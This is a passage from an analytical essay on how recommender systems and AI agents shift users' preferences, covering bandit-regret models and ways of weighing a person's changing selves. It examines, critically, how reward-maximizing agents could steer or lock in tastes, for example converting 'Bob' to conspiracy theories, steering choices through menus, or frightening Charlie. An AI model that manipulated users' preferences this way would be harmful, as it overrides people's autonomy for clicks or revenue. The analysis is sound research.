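*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes two ways to obtain such a rule, borrowing one from existing literature and learning one from data. The rules above are borrowed, some from models of how people influence each other in conversation. Curmei and colleagues list a comparison with data from a working recommender as the last step of their method, but say they didn't carry it out. Jiang and colleagues used synthetic data and note that a user's interest is a hidden variable, so researchers would need a good proxy for it.

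More data won't automatically solve this problem, because people's choices can change without their tastes changing. Someone who watches five horror films in a row may be growing fond of horror, or may have loved it all along. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes this as an old problem in economics: past choices can cause later ones, or both can reflect a stable taste that the researcher can't see.

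A recommendation can also change a user's choice directly, without changing her tastes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), also about Netflix, assumes that recommending a title adds a bonus to the value the user places on it. Suppose she values a thriller at 5 and a sitcom at 4, and the bonus is 2. She watches the sitcom if Netflix recommends it and the thriller if it doesn't.

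A third possibility is that she is discovering tastes she already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people whose underlying tastes are fixed, but who learn what they like from what they consume. Their evaluations shift in ways that look like changing preferences. If a platform always offers two things together, people may credit the wrong one for their enjoyment.

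These alternatives make some figures hard to interpret. *MEMOIR* (2026) measured how much Amazon reviewers' purchases changed between periods, in electronics and in clothing, shoes and jewellery. On a scale from 0 for an identical mix of categories to 1 for no overlap, the average change was 0.795, and the typical user reviewed only new items in every period. The paper treats this as confirmation that preferences commonly evolve. But purchases can also change while tastes stay the same, since someone who buys headphones in March and a charger in June may not need a second pair of headphones.

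Evidence about recommenders' influence on political content is also mixed. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan or false material, while records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), findings on whether recommenders narrow what people consume often conflict, and studies of real platforms are limited by short observation periods and the platforms' restrictions.

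Recent models are more detailed, but they still rest largely on assumptions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) extends the analysis by Rossi and colleagues beyond a single reader and a simple recommender. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assumes that users can recover their original opinions by consuming less, and justifies this by citing hedonic adaptation and surveys in which people report managing their feeds strategically. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses real retweets to estimate which accounts an algorithm favoured in the following month, but it doesn't model how seeing those accounts changes what people like.

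Researchers can also test the effect of recommendations on simulated users, which is cheaper than recruiting people. In *SimUSER* (2025), a language model played 50 users of a service that recommended only action and horror films. After browsing more than twenty pages, the simulated users tended to rate those genres higher and very different ones lower. This matches the mere-exposure effect, but the language model may have learned from its training text that people are supposed to react this way.

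Chatbots don't fit these equations easily, because a feed selects from a fixed set of items while a chatbot composes each answer for the user. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, an item identical to the user's taste earns the maximum reward both for pleasing her and for leaving her tastes unchanged. Feeds rarely have such an item, but a chatbot could produce one by telling her what she already thinks.

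### Is stationarity a neutral aim?

That perfect echo would count as non-manipulation, which suggests that stationarity is a less harmless goal than it sounds. The reward p_t·p_0 also doesn't depend on whether the user enjoys anything. An item she has no feelings about, with an affinity of exactly 0, never changes her tastes, so a feed of only such items would score perfectly. The mixture of two items at 30 degrees avoids this because she starts with an affinity of 0.87 for each, but the designer chose those items and the reward doesn't require them.

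In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a user's preferences don't change if she sees nothing, so holding her at p_0 keeps her where she would have been without the recommender. They acknowledge that real preferences may also evolve through internal processes. In that case, holding her at p_0 would prevent changes that would have happened without the recommender.

Suppose that after a break-up a listener's taste for sad songs stands at 0.8, while her usual level is 0.2. She adapts with strength 0.1, and mere exposure acts on her with strength 0.2. Her taste then changes at each step by

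0.2(v − 0.8) + 0.1(0.2 − 0.8),

where v is the sadness of the song. To keep this at zero, the recommender has to play songs with v = 1.1, which are sadder than her present taste, and go on playing them. Her preferences stay perfectly still because the feed stops her from recovering. This is lock-in, produced by an objective intended to prevent manipulation.

Stationarity also favours whatever people happened to encounter first. These models give users preferences even for content they have never seen, so p_0 includes a preference about jazz for a teenager who has heard only pop and has no considered view of it. If she would love jazz after a few albums, a recommender that keeps her at p_0 prevents her from finding that out. The distance from p_0, like the DR-MDP definition of influence, does not distinguish an introduction to jazz from a conversion to conspiracy theories.

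## What can an agent learn when its past actions change the rewards?

Researchers disagree about how recommendations change tastes, so a recommender may have to learn this from its own experience. The standard model of such learning is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each of T rounds, a learner pulls one of several arms, for example by showing one kind of article, and sees only that arm's reward. It has to balance trying arms it knows little about against pulling the one that has given the highest rewards so far.

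Regret is the amount by which the learner falls short of a benchmark, usually the best single arm. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, for example as √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the learner can be said to match the benchmark. If regret grows in proportion to T (linear regret), the learner keeps falling short at the same rate however long it runs.

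### Two ways to measure regret

When earlier pulls don't affect later rewards, it is clear what the best arm would have earned. When they do, the usual definition of regret keeps the learner's actual history and replaces only the current action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the world reacts to one series of actions while the learner secretly plays another. They propose policy regret, which replays the whole run from the start. In terms of rewards, it is

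max_y Σ r_t(y, …, y) − E[ Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_t) ],

where r_t is the reward in round t, which may depend on every action so far, and y is a single action repeated throughout.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a news feed's reward depends on what it showed the reader last time.

| Last item shown | Reward for clickbait | Reward for news |
|---|---|---|
| News | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Clickbait | 0.3 | 0.1 |

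The reader starts as though she had just seen news. Clickbait always earns 0.2 more than news in the current round, so a greedy feed always shows it. Over 100 rounds, the greedy feed earns 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. Its ordinary regret is zero, because in every round news would have earned less from a reader with that history. But a feed that always showed news would have earned 80, so the greedy feed's policy regret is 49.3. The news feed has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 20 because clickbait would have earned 0.2 more in any single round.

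Arora and colleagues add that an algorithm can keep ordinary regret low by finding an action that ruins every later reward, because the rewards are then terrible both for the algorithm and for the arms it is compared with.

### Influence has to wear off

Policy regret is a better measure, but Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep it low in every case. Any learner must choose some arm y first with a probability p above zero. If choosing y in the first round makes every later reward 0, while choosing any other arm makes every later reward 1, the learner's policy regret over T rounds is about pT, and no later choice can reduce it.

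This matters when an agent influences people, because some first impressions may be permanent. If one piece of clickbait permanently ended a reader's trust, a feed that learned only from that reader would learn this only after the trust was gone.

An agent can learn more if only the last m actions affect the present reward. In that case, Arora and colleagues give an ordinary bandit algorithm low policy regret by making it repeat each chosen action for a batch of rounds and showing it only the average reward. With batches of ten, clickbait averages 0.37 after a batch of news and 0.30 after a batch of clickbait. News averages 0.80 after news and 0.73 after clickbait, so it now has the higher average in either case. The algorithm doesn't need to know m, but the batches must be longer than m.

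This change slows learning. An algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like √T then has a policy regret that grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the policy regret is 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret of 1,000. In 2012, Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better method existed.

### Rewards that fall or rise with use

The bounded-memory result covers any reaction to the last m actions. Other researchers assume more about how a pull changes later rewards, and some of their models allow effects that never wear off.

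In *Rotting Bandits* (2017), the average reward of arm i on its nth pull is μ_i(n), which is positive and never increases with n. Someone who knew these numbers could maximize the total reward by being greedy, always pulling the arm with the highest next reward. If one song would earn 10, 6 and 2 on successive plays and another 7, 5 and 3, the greedy order earns 10, 7, 6 and 5 over four rounds, the four highest numbers available. The main claim of *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) is that falling rewards are no harder to learn than fixed ones, for which the best achievable regret over T rounds grows like √T. Some loss is unavoidable even without noise, because the learner discovers a drop only by pulling the arm again. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) credits Heidari and colleagues with a lower bound on this loss of order kL, where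 k is the number of arms and L the largest drop.

A feed with an endless supply of new items can always drop a stale one, but it must then search for a good replacement. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) gives a method with regret of about ϱ^(1/3)·T over T rounds, where ϱ is the most an item's reward can fall each time it is shown. If rewards fall slowly enough, the regret is about √T.

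Rising bandits make the opposite assumption, that an arm's expected reward μ_i(n) never decreases with the number of pulls n. If the rewards are known, the best plan is to pull a single arm throughout, because switching to a second arm means starting at that arm's lowest rewards. So if a person enjoys each activity more the more she does it, an agent that maximises total reward has a reason to concentrate her life on one activity.

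The difficulty is to identify the right arm early enough. Suppose a child enjoys piano and violin equally at first, and her enjoyment of both grows at the same rate, until one levels off and the other keeps growing. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) studies pairs of arms that can be identical for up to T^β pulls. With noisy rewards, any learner's worst-case regret is at least about

(T^β + T^(2/3)) / (64√e).

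If β is 1, the arms may look the same for a fixed share of the run, and no algorithm can avoid linear regret. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) tested algorithms on a case like this, where the better arm could be identified only after a number of pulls proportional to T. Most of the algorithms earned more per round than the optimal policy at first, but several of them ended with linear regret.

These models of rising rewards usually also assume that the gains shrink over time. This assumption rules out the child who rates her first ten algebra lessons at −1 and later ones at 6. A tutor that relied on it would conclude from ten lessons without improvement that none was coming, and would give up just before she began to enjoy the lessons.

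### Rewards that recover with rest

A song heard too often can become enjoyable again after a break. In one group of models of this effect, the reward from arm i is a function f_i(d) of the number of rounds d since the agent last pulled that arm. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) places Kleinberg and Immorlica's recharging bandits and Pike-Burke and Grünewälder's recovering bandits in this group. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder assume that each function comes from a known family of smooth random curves.

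These models count only the time since the last pull, so a song played once yesterday and a song played daily for a month recover equally fast. Leqi and colleagues instead give each arm a satiation level s, which depends on the whole history:

s_t = γ(s_{t−1} + u_{t−1}) + z_{t−1}.

Here u_{t−1} is 1 if the learner pulled the arm in the previous round and 0 if it didn't, γ is the share of satiation that carries over, and z is random noise. The reward for pulling the arm is

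b − λs_t,

where b is the base reward and λ measures how much satiation reduces it. Satiation starts at 0.

Suppose Alice's base reward for pizza is 10, with γ = 0.5, λ = 4 and no noise. Eating pizza four nights in a row earns her 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, and the reward would approach 6 if she continued. If she stops after the fourth night, her next pizza earns about 8.1 after one night off, or about 9.1 after two.

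The greedy policy can now fail. Suppose salad earns 7. Over three nights, a greedy assistant orders pizza twice for 10 + 8, and on the third night both dishes earn 7, for a total of 25. Ordering pizza, salad, then pizza earns 10 + 7 + 9 = 26, because Alice's appetite for pizza recovers on the night she eats salad. Leqi and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal if all arms have the same b, γ and λ and there is no noise. In that case the policy cycles through the arms, which may help explain why people seek variety without planning for it.

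In general, finding the best sequence of actions requires a search that grows exponentially with the sequence's length. A faster method plans w rounds, carries them out, and then plans the next w. If w is about √T, where T is the total number of rounds, this method's total reward falls short of the best sequence's by at most an amount that grows like √T. In a test with five arms and thirty rounds, computing the best full plan took 1,610 seconds, while planning up to fifteen rounds at a time took less than two seconds and earned a similar total reward.

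If the learner doesn't know γ and λ, it can estimate them by pulling each arm many times in a row. The first pull reveals b, and each later one reveals how far the reward has dropped below b. Successive drops follow the rule

x_{j+1} = γx_j + λγ + noise.

For Alice's pizza, the drops are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, so each is half the previous one plus 2. Fitting a line that predicts each drop from the previous one gives γ as the slope and λγ as the intercept. The Explore-Estimate-Plan algorithm uses about T^(2/3) rounds to estimate these values, then plans with the estimates. Its regret grows no faster than √K · T^(2/3) · log T, where K is the number of arms.

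However, that guarantee uses a more lenient benchmark than policy regret. It divides the run into blocks of w rounds and compares the learner's reward in each block with that of the best plan starting from the state in which the learner left the user. If exploration made Alice sick of pizza, the best plan also starts with her sick of pizza. Leqi and colleagues chose this benchmark because nobody can reset a user's satiation. It does little harm here because satiation fades, but it would leave out most of the loss from a lasting change.

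Satiation is also the least troubling way for rewards to change because, like hunger, it doesn't put Alice's earlier and later selves in conflict. The model treats each arm separately, which Leqi and colleagues admit is unrealistic, because a diner tired of one pizzeria will probably avoid another.

### Users who leave

A dissatisfied user may also stop using the service, which ends all further reward from her. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) models T users who arrive one after another, each with a fixed type that the recommender can't see. A user clicks on a recommendation from category a with probability P_a, which depends on her type. If she doesn't click, she leaves with probability Λ_a.

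If all users have the same type, the best policy always recommends the category with the highest value of

P_a / (Λ_a(1 − P_a)),

which is the expected number of clicks before she leaves. A category with a 50% click rate whose failures always drive users away earns 1 click on average. One with a 40% click rate whose failures drive away only half earns 1.33.

With two types, no fixed category may be best. In the paper's example, users leave the first time they don't click.

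| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Clicks on category 2 | 40% | 39% |

The best policy starts with category 2 and switches to category 1 from the seventh recommendation. Type x users are slightly more likely to click on category 2, so each click raises the probability that the user is type x, from 40% at the start to about 44% after six clicks. Category 1 is still less likely to get the next click, but a type x user who receives it will probably stay longer. The switch makes type y users more likely to leave, but the extra clicks from type x users outweigh this loss.

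Any policy that sticks to one category has linear regret here, which means its total loss grows in proportion to the number of users. The loss per user can still be very small. By the paper's formula, always recommending category 2 loses only about 17 clicks per million users.

Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly like √T for users of a single type, and for two types with two categories if every user leaves at the first failure. They leave open the cases of more categories and of two types who sometimes stay after a failure. The recommender can learn because a mistake that drives one user away doesn't affect the next. But in this model the users' tastes never change, only how long they stay.

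### Users whose tastes follow their choices

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, let the tastes themselves change. In each round, the recommender shows a menu of k items out of n, and the user picks one. Her memory v records each item's share of her past choices. Each item has a score f_i(v) that depends on this memory, and she picks item i from the menu with probability

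f_i(v) / Σ f_j(v), summed over the items j on the menu.

The recommender receives a reward, such as advertising revenue, for the item the user chooses, and these rewards can change in any way over time. The recommender can't force her choice, and the mixes of choices it can bring about depend on her history.

Agarwal and Brown prove that two natural benchmarks are unattainable, even for a recommender that has an exact model of how a user's tastes respond to her choices. One is the best mix of choices available at the beginning. Suppose a user with no history splits her choices evenly between sport and chess, but watching sport lowers her interest in chess. After a few weeks of an even split, there may be no menu that would get her to choose chess half the time, in which case no recommender could sustain the mix that the benchmark assumes.

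The other is the best fixed way of choosing menus. Suppose only sport and news earn money at first, and later only chess does. A recommender that had offered news and chess together from the start would have built up the user's taste for chess. But it would have lost money early on, and gained nothing in return if chess had never become profitable. A recommender that can't predict the change has to choose which taste to build before it's clear which will be profitable, and by then the user's history is too long to alter quickly.

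The recommender can match any mix of choices that it could produce, by choosing suitable menus, whatever the user had chosen before. If she always liked all items equally and each menu had five items, these would be the mixes in which no item makes up more than one fifth of her choices. Agarwal and Brown use these mixes as a benchmark and give an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly like T^(3/4). The algorithm assumes that every item keeps a minimum appeal and that the recommender can infer the user's scores for items after any history from her scores after a small range of histories. Under suitable conditions, the benchmark includes close approximations to all sufficiently varied mixes.

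They conclude that a recommender can't hope to optimise over patterns that lead people down "rabbit holes" but can optimise over varied ones, and they see this as an argument for variety. But the argument is about what is easy to learn. Leaving rabbit holes out of a benchmark doesn't show that they are unprofitable, and a recommender that happened to find a lucrative one could beat the benchmark.

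An agent's prospects for steering a user's preferences change when the user's memory fades. Agarwal and Brown's *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) models this by giving older choices less weight. The table shows how regret depends on the user and the benchmark. An "always available" mix is one the recommender can produce after any history.

| How long her choices count | How scores respond to memory | Benchmark | Regret |
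|---|---|---|---|
| About T^c rounds | Smoothly | Always available mixes | About T^(1−c/4) |
| About √T rounds | Smoothly, and liking grows with familiarity | Almost any mix | About T^(3/4) |
| A fixed number of rounds | Liking grows with familiarity | Almost any mix | About T^(5/6), if rewards rarely change |
| A fixed number of rounds | Smoothly, but otherwise in any way | Always available mixes | Linear, for runs of up to about n^(log n) rounds |

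"Liking grows with familiarity" means that an item's score stays within a fixed factor of its share of the user's memory, plus a small constant. Agarwal and Brown suggest that a recommender could get such users to almost always choose the item that earns it the most.

One of their algorithms does this by keeping the target item on every menu and filling the other places with the items the user has chosen least. Suppose the small constant is 0.01 and the target makes up a third of her recent choices. The target then scores 0.34, while two items absent from her recent choices score 0.01 each. She picks the target 94% of the time, which makes it even more familiar. The recommender largely determines the outcome even though she chooses freely from each menu.

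Without some structure of this kind, finding the best self-sustaining mix is computationally intractable in general, even if the rewards are fixed and the recommender has a complete description of the user's tastes.

### The same guarantee applied to Bob

These learners all maximise the rewards they receive. If the rewards are a person's ratings at the time, the learner is maximising the real-time objective. If the rewards are clicks or revenue, her satisfaction matters only when it affects clicks or revenue. In the simulations in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, users were generally best off when they adjusted their clicking to protect their opinions, but the platform did best when users kept clicking at a fixed rate.

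Bob, who turns into a conspiracy theorist after one exposure and back after one step without it, has a memory of a single action. Once his scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the batching guarantee applies, so a standard bandit algorithm run in batches will learn to show him conspiracy theories in nearly every round, without any model of his psychology. Over ten rounds, a system that leaves natural Bob alone has zero ordinary regret but a policy regret of 800 − 100 = 700. Policy regret was also high for the greedy news feed. It correctly ranks the policies by reward in both cases, but in Bob's case the reward itself is the problem.

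A designer could use natural Bob's scores instead, but a bandit learner receives only the reward for its latest action. Once Bob has changed, his ratings no longer show what natural Bob would think. The designer would have to question Bob before he changes or find someone similar who hasn't been exposed.

An agent also has to influence people to learn how its influence works, and regret measures only the reward lost while it learns. With five arms and 1,000 rounds, Explore-Estimate-Plan pulls each arm about twenty times in a row. That is tolerable for songs, but twenty conspiracy videos in a row could have the effect on Bob that the experiment was meant to warn about. Even if the effect is permanent, a platform can learn about it from its first users and use that knowledge to help or harm later ones.

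*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies how an observer could infer what a person wants while she is still learning how to get it. It assumes either that her average regret shrinks towards zero or that she chooses using estimates of reward that she keeps updating. Where her actions change her situation, it uses policy regret, which compares her results with those of the best policy followed from the start. This could help an agent treat a child's early ratings of algebra as a beginner's estimates. But her ratings might rise in the same way if the lessons had changed what she valued, and an agent that assumed she was learning would mistake that change for a better estimate of what she already valued.

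## Can a person's successive preference states be treated as several people to be served at once?

Under the real-time objective, natural Bob's scores stop counting once the system has converted him, and under the final-preference objective they never count. In another approach, the agent treats each preference state as a principal, someone on whose behalf it acts, and tries to serve all of them throughout the run. Economists have long studied how to act for several people who disagree, and some philosophers think similar methods suit one person who disagrees with herself over time.

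### Adding up the selves

The simplest method gives each preference state θ a weight w_θ of zero or more and looks for the policy that maximises

Σ_θ w_θ · EU_θ(π).

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total utility that the person in state θ would assign to the whole run under policy π, including the steps when she is in another state.

The usual argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is hard to defend if another policy would be better for one principal and worse for none. A policy with no such alternative is called Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, summarise Harsanyi's theorem as saying that if the principals agree on how likely each outcome is under each policy, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

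To see why, plot each policy as a point, with one principal's expected score on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The agent can choose between two policies at random, so the points fill a shape without dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge, and at any point there a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights. (If one principal has a weight of zero, the agent must also break ties in that principal's favour.)

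The theorem doesn't say which weights to use, and in Bob's case everything depends on them. Each exposure to conspiracy theories costs natural Bob 110 points compared with inaction and gains influenced Bob 200. No policy can please one Bob more without displeasing the other, so every policy is Pareto-optimal. If natural Bob has weight w and influenced Bob has 1 − w, doing nothing is better when

110w > 200(1 − w),

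which means when w is above about 0.65. With equal weights, the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step.

The real-time objective can favour influence that every self opposes. Fixed weights avoid this, because if every self prefers inaction, inaction has the higher weighted sum.

### Pettigrew's collective

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applies this idea to a person's own decisions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he wrote his 2019 book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour having the child. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values.

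Each self has a local utility function, which represents what the person values at that time. The person makes decisions with a global utility function, a weighted average of the local ones. A University of Bristol summary of the project compares this to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea level. This comparison is weaker support for averaging than it may seem, because the scientists are all estimating the same quantity, while the childless self and the parent may not be estimating anything.

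The summary describes finding the right weights as the book's major work, and the second part is about them. It discusses past selves separately, including decisions made on a deathbed, when a person has almost no future selves left. The weights matter just as much for an AI agent. For example, if they depend on how long each self lasts, an agent that can prolong a self can also increase that self's weight.

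Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's framework as a significant step forward but raise two difficulties. One is that if a person sets new weights at each decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. Suppose Bob always gives 70% of the weight to his present self. While he is natural Bob, inaction wins by 77 to 60. If a friend then converts him, the 70% goes to influenced Bob, and exposure wins by 140 to 33. An agent that followed his latest weights would switch from inaction to exposure as soon as he changed.

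The other difficulty is that a person's weights may not be separate from her present values. When natural Bob gives −100 to an exposure after his conversion, his score arguably already reflects how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist. Weighting that score against influenced Bob's could then count the same opinion twice.

Pettigrew designed the averaging method for someone choosing her own future. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) later notes that forces outside a person can also change her values, and that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. This question is central for an AI agent that can cause such changes.

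### Bykvist's married and unmarried selves

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. He argues that what counts is how she feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about a life she never led.

This rule can disagree with a weighted average. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that her two possible selves score the two lives as follows.

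| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Her married self | 4 | 6 |
| Her single self | 9 | 5 |

If her married and single selves get equal weight, married life averages 6.5 and single life 5.5, so she should marry. Bykvist's rule counts only the score she would give each life while living it, which is 4 for married life and 5 for single life, so she should stay single. The single self's 9 for marriage doesn't count because she isn't living that life.

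This is a sensible way to discount idle envy. But it also excludes natural Bob's horror at the life of a conspiracy theorist, because he would feel it only when he wasn't leading that life. Bob would give 10 to each step of his natural life, and as a conspiracy theorist he would give 100 to each step of exposure, so an agent that followed Bykvist's rule would convert him. Carroll and colleagues object that the approach relies on trusting the judgement of future selves, which is questionable if someone has unduly influenced them.

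In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that we risk incoherence if we accept both that a person's preferences determine what is better for her and that her desires determine what is good for her. The marriage example suggests how this could happen. If the woman stays single, she prefers marriage, so marriage would be better for her. But she would be satisfied to degree 5 with single life and only to degree 4 with marriage, so single life would be better for her.

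### How selves differ from a group of people

A committee's members are usually settled before it makes a decision, but a person's future selves depend partly on what the agent does, so the agent can influence who its principals are. If every reachable self has equal weight, an agent that becomes persuasive enough to turn Bob into any of ten kinds of conspiracy theorist, instead of just one, can outvote the Bob who would have developed without its influence. If only the selves that come to exist count, the agent can avoid an objection by preventing the self who would object from ever existing.

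This problem can also arise with real groups whose members' preferences can change. Carroll and colleagues point out that some methods of making collective decisions over time would have an agent begin with actions that everyone dislikes if those actions lead people to agree later.

Comparing the selves' scores is a further problem. With fixed weights, adding a constant to all of one self's scores doesn't change how the policies rank, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. This is an advantage over the real-time objective, which can depend on such constants. But multiplying one self's scores can change which policy wins. If natural Bob has 70% of the weight, inaction wins by 77 to 60. If influenced Bob's scores are then doubled, exposure wins by 120 to 77, even though neither Bob's preferences have changed.

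Reward learning doesn't provide a common scale for comparing the selves' preferences. The Bradley–Terry model assigns larger reward gaps between options to a self who chooses more consistently. Influenced Bob might choose more consistently because he cares more, or because he has stopped considering alternatives. The model represents both as a stronger preference, so adding the selves' learned rewards could give a closed-minded self more influence than a thoughtful one.

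People in a group can negotiate and refuse a bad deal, but a person's later self can't take part in today's negotiations. Someone has to predict what she would accept, and she may later disagree with the prediction, when the earlier self can no longer defend the agreement. An AI agent could enforce the agreement, since it can commit to a plan more credibly than a person can, but Carroll and colleagues note that this assumes the later self can't switch the agent off.

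### The bidding problem

A person's successive selves might also exaggerate their preferences. Defenders of the real-time objective could argue that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, natural Bob should object more strongly when the run is longer. On this view, his −100 is too small for a longer run, and a stronger objection would protect him.

Over three steps, constant exposure scores 100 on the real-time objective and inaction scores 30. If natural Bob changes his score for an exposure to −200, constant exposure totals 0 and inaction scores higher. But if natural Bob may adjust his score to get the result he wants, influenced Bob should be allowed to do the same. When influenced Bob raises his score to 200, exposure again scores higher, with −200 + 200 + 200 = 200. Natural Bob then changes his score to −400, influenced Bob raises his to 300, and so on. Carroll and colleagues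 observe that this process never settles.

Developers could end the bidding by rescaling each self's scores separately, so that his worst action scores 0 and his best scores 1. Natural Bob would give 1 to inaction and 0 to exposure, and influenced Bob would do the opposite. On the real-time objective, a three-step run that starts with natural Bob then earns 3 for inaction and 2 for constant exposure, so the system leaves him alone. If the run starts with influenced Bob, exposure earns 3 and inaction 2, so the system keeps him as he is. However long the run, the system favors whichever Bob is there at the start. The rescaling also gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate one.

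### When principals expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals agree about the facts. Critch and Russell show what changes when principals disagree, using the example of two people whose robot will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. One is 90% sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

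If the robot always splits the cake, each person gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both would prefer this bet.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of the two people's utilities can't carry out the bet. Suppose the first person has weight r and the second 1 − r. Giving the first person the whole cake is at least as good as splitting it only if 30r ≥ 20, so r must be at least two thirds. Giving the second person the whole cake requires r to be at most one third. No single value of r satisfies both conditions.

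The weights must therefore change with what the robot observes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives two requirements for a Pareto-optimal machine. It must use each person's own beliefs to evaluate how well an action serves that person, and it must shift weight towards people whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If the two people start with equal weights and the cake is red, the robot multiplies the weight of the person who expected red by 0.9 and the other person's by 0.1. The first person now has 90% of the total weight, so giving her the whole cake scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

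The gain exists only because each person expects to win. The bet produces 30 points in total whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. Two adults may still be entitled to make that bet, but it is less clear that an agent should make it between two selves of one person.

In a DR-MDP, this issue doesn't arise directly, because a single transition function supplies the probabilities for every self, so fixed weights are enough. But researchers could extend the model to give each self its own beliefs. Suppose natural Bob sees a 10% chance that leaked documents will prove the conspiracy by June, and influenced Bob sees a 90% chance. If no documents appear, influenced Bob's weight relative to natural Bob's falls by a factor of nine.

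Accuracy about facts is a poor reason for authority over values, though it is appealing that a self with discredited beliefs would lose influence. If later Alice is better at predicting which restaurants will close, that doesn't make her right about whether to eat fast food. Critch and Russell also assume that, when the principals create the machine, they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Influenced Bob doesn't exist at that point, so he can't accept a bet about June. If the system creates him in July, he will already know the answer, and counting that as a successful prediction would give him an unfair advantage.

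### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues propose a method that avoids adding scores across selves. Under their condition of unambiguous desirability (UD), every self the person could become must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no participant would do better by leaving it. Inaction always meets this condition, so the condition alone doesn't require the agent to be useful. Under the full objective, ParetoUD, the agent therefore chooses a policy that meets the condition and that no other such policy dominates. One policy dominates another if every self rates it at least as highly and some self rates it higher.

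In the paper's example of a success, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The assistant can persuade Taylor to choose either career, or it can do nothing. The run lasts one step, and these made-up scores match the preferences in the example.

| Taylor's preference state | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
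| Teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Taylor's cook self and teacher self disagree about the best career, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But every self prefers either career to staying stuck. Both careers pass the UD condition and dominate inaction, and neither dominates the other. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should therefore help Taylor choose a career, even though this changes Taylor's preferences.

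ParetoUD doesn't determine which career the assistant should favour. Carroll and colleagues allow an arbitrary choice and suggest that future work could use methods from social choice to divide the gains fairly between selves. The choice could matter a great deal to Taylor. If a cooking school paid the assistant's developers to favour cooking, the assistant could still satisfy ParetoUD.

For Bob, ParetoUD permits only inaction. Even one exposure over three steps lowers natural Bob's total from 30 to −80, so he vetoes it. A small probability of exposure would also lower his expected total. Influenced Bob objects to inaction but can't veto it, because the condition compares everything else with inaction.

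This result seems right for conspiracy theories, but the same rule can block useful help, such as tutoring a child who would rather play than learn algebra. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only acceptable policy in many settings, and suggest that developers then reconsider whether to build the system.

### What the veto misses

ParetoUD doesn't need a common scale. Multiplying all of one self's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes whether that self prefers a policy to inaction, so Bob's endless bidding would achieve nothing.

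Selves could still misuse the veto. If Taylor's cook self falsely claimed that teaching would be worse than staying stuck, only cooking would pass. If the teacher self also made the same false claim about cooking, neither career would pass and Taylor would stay stuck.

Ignoring constants also has a drawback, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and gets a score of −1. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units and therefore drinks two. His original self gives two units the best possible score, 0, but his anxious self gives them −5, partly because of the anxiety.

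Under ParetoUD, frightening Charlie is acceptable. His anxious self also prefers drinking two units, because drinking one would leave him just as anxious and even further from his target. The anxiety lowers both of his scores equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. ParetoUD compares policies by each self's preferences, but doesn't consider whether it is better to be one self than another. Carroll and colleagues describe this result as hard to assess.

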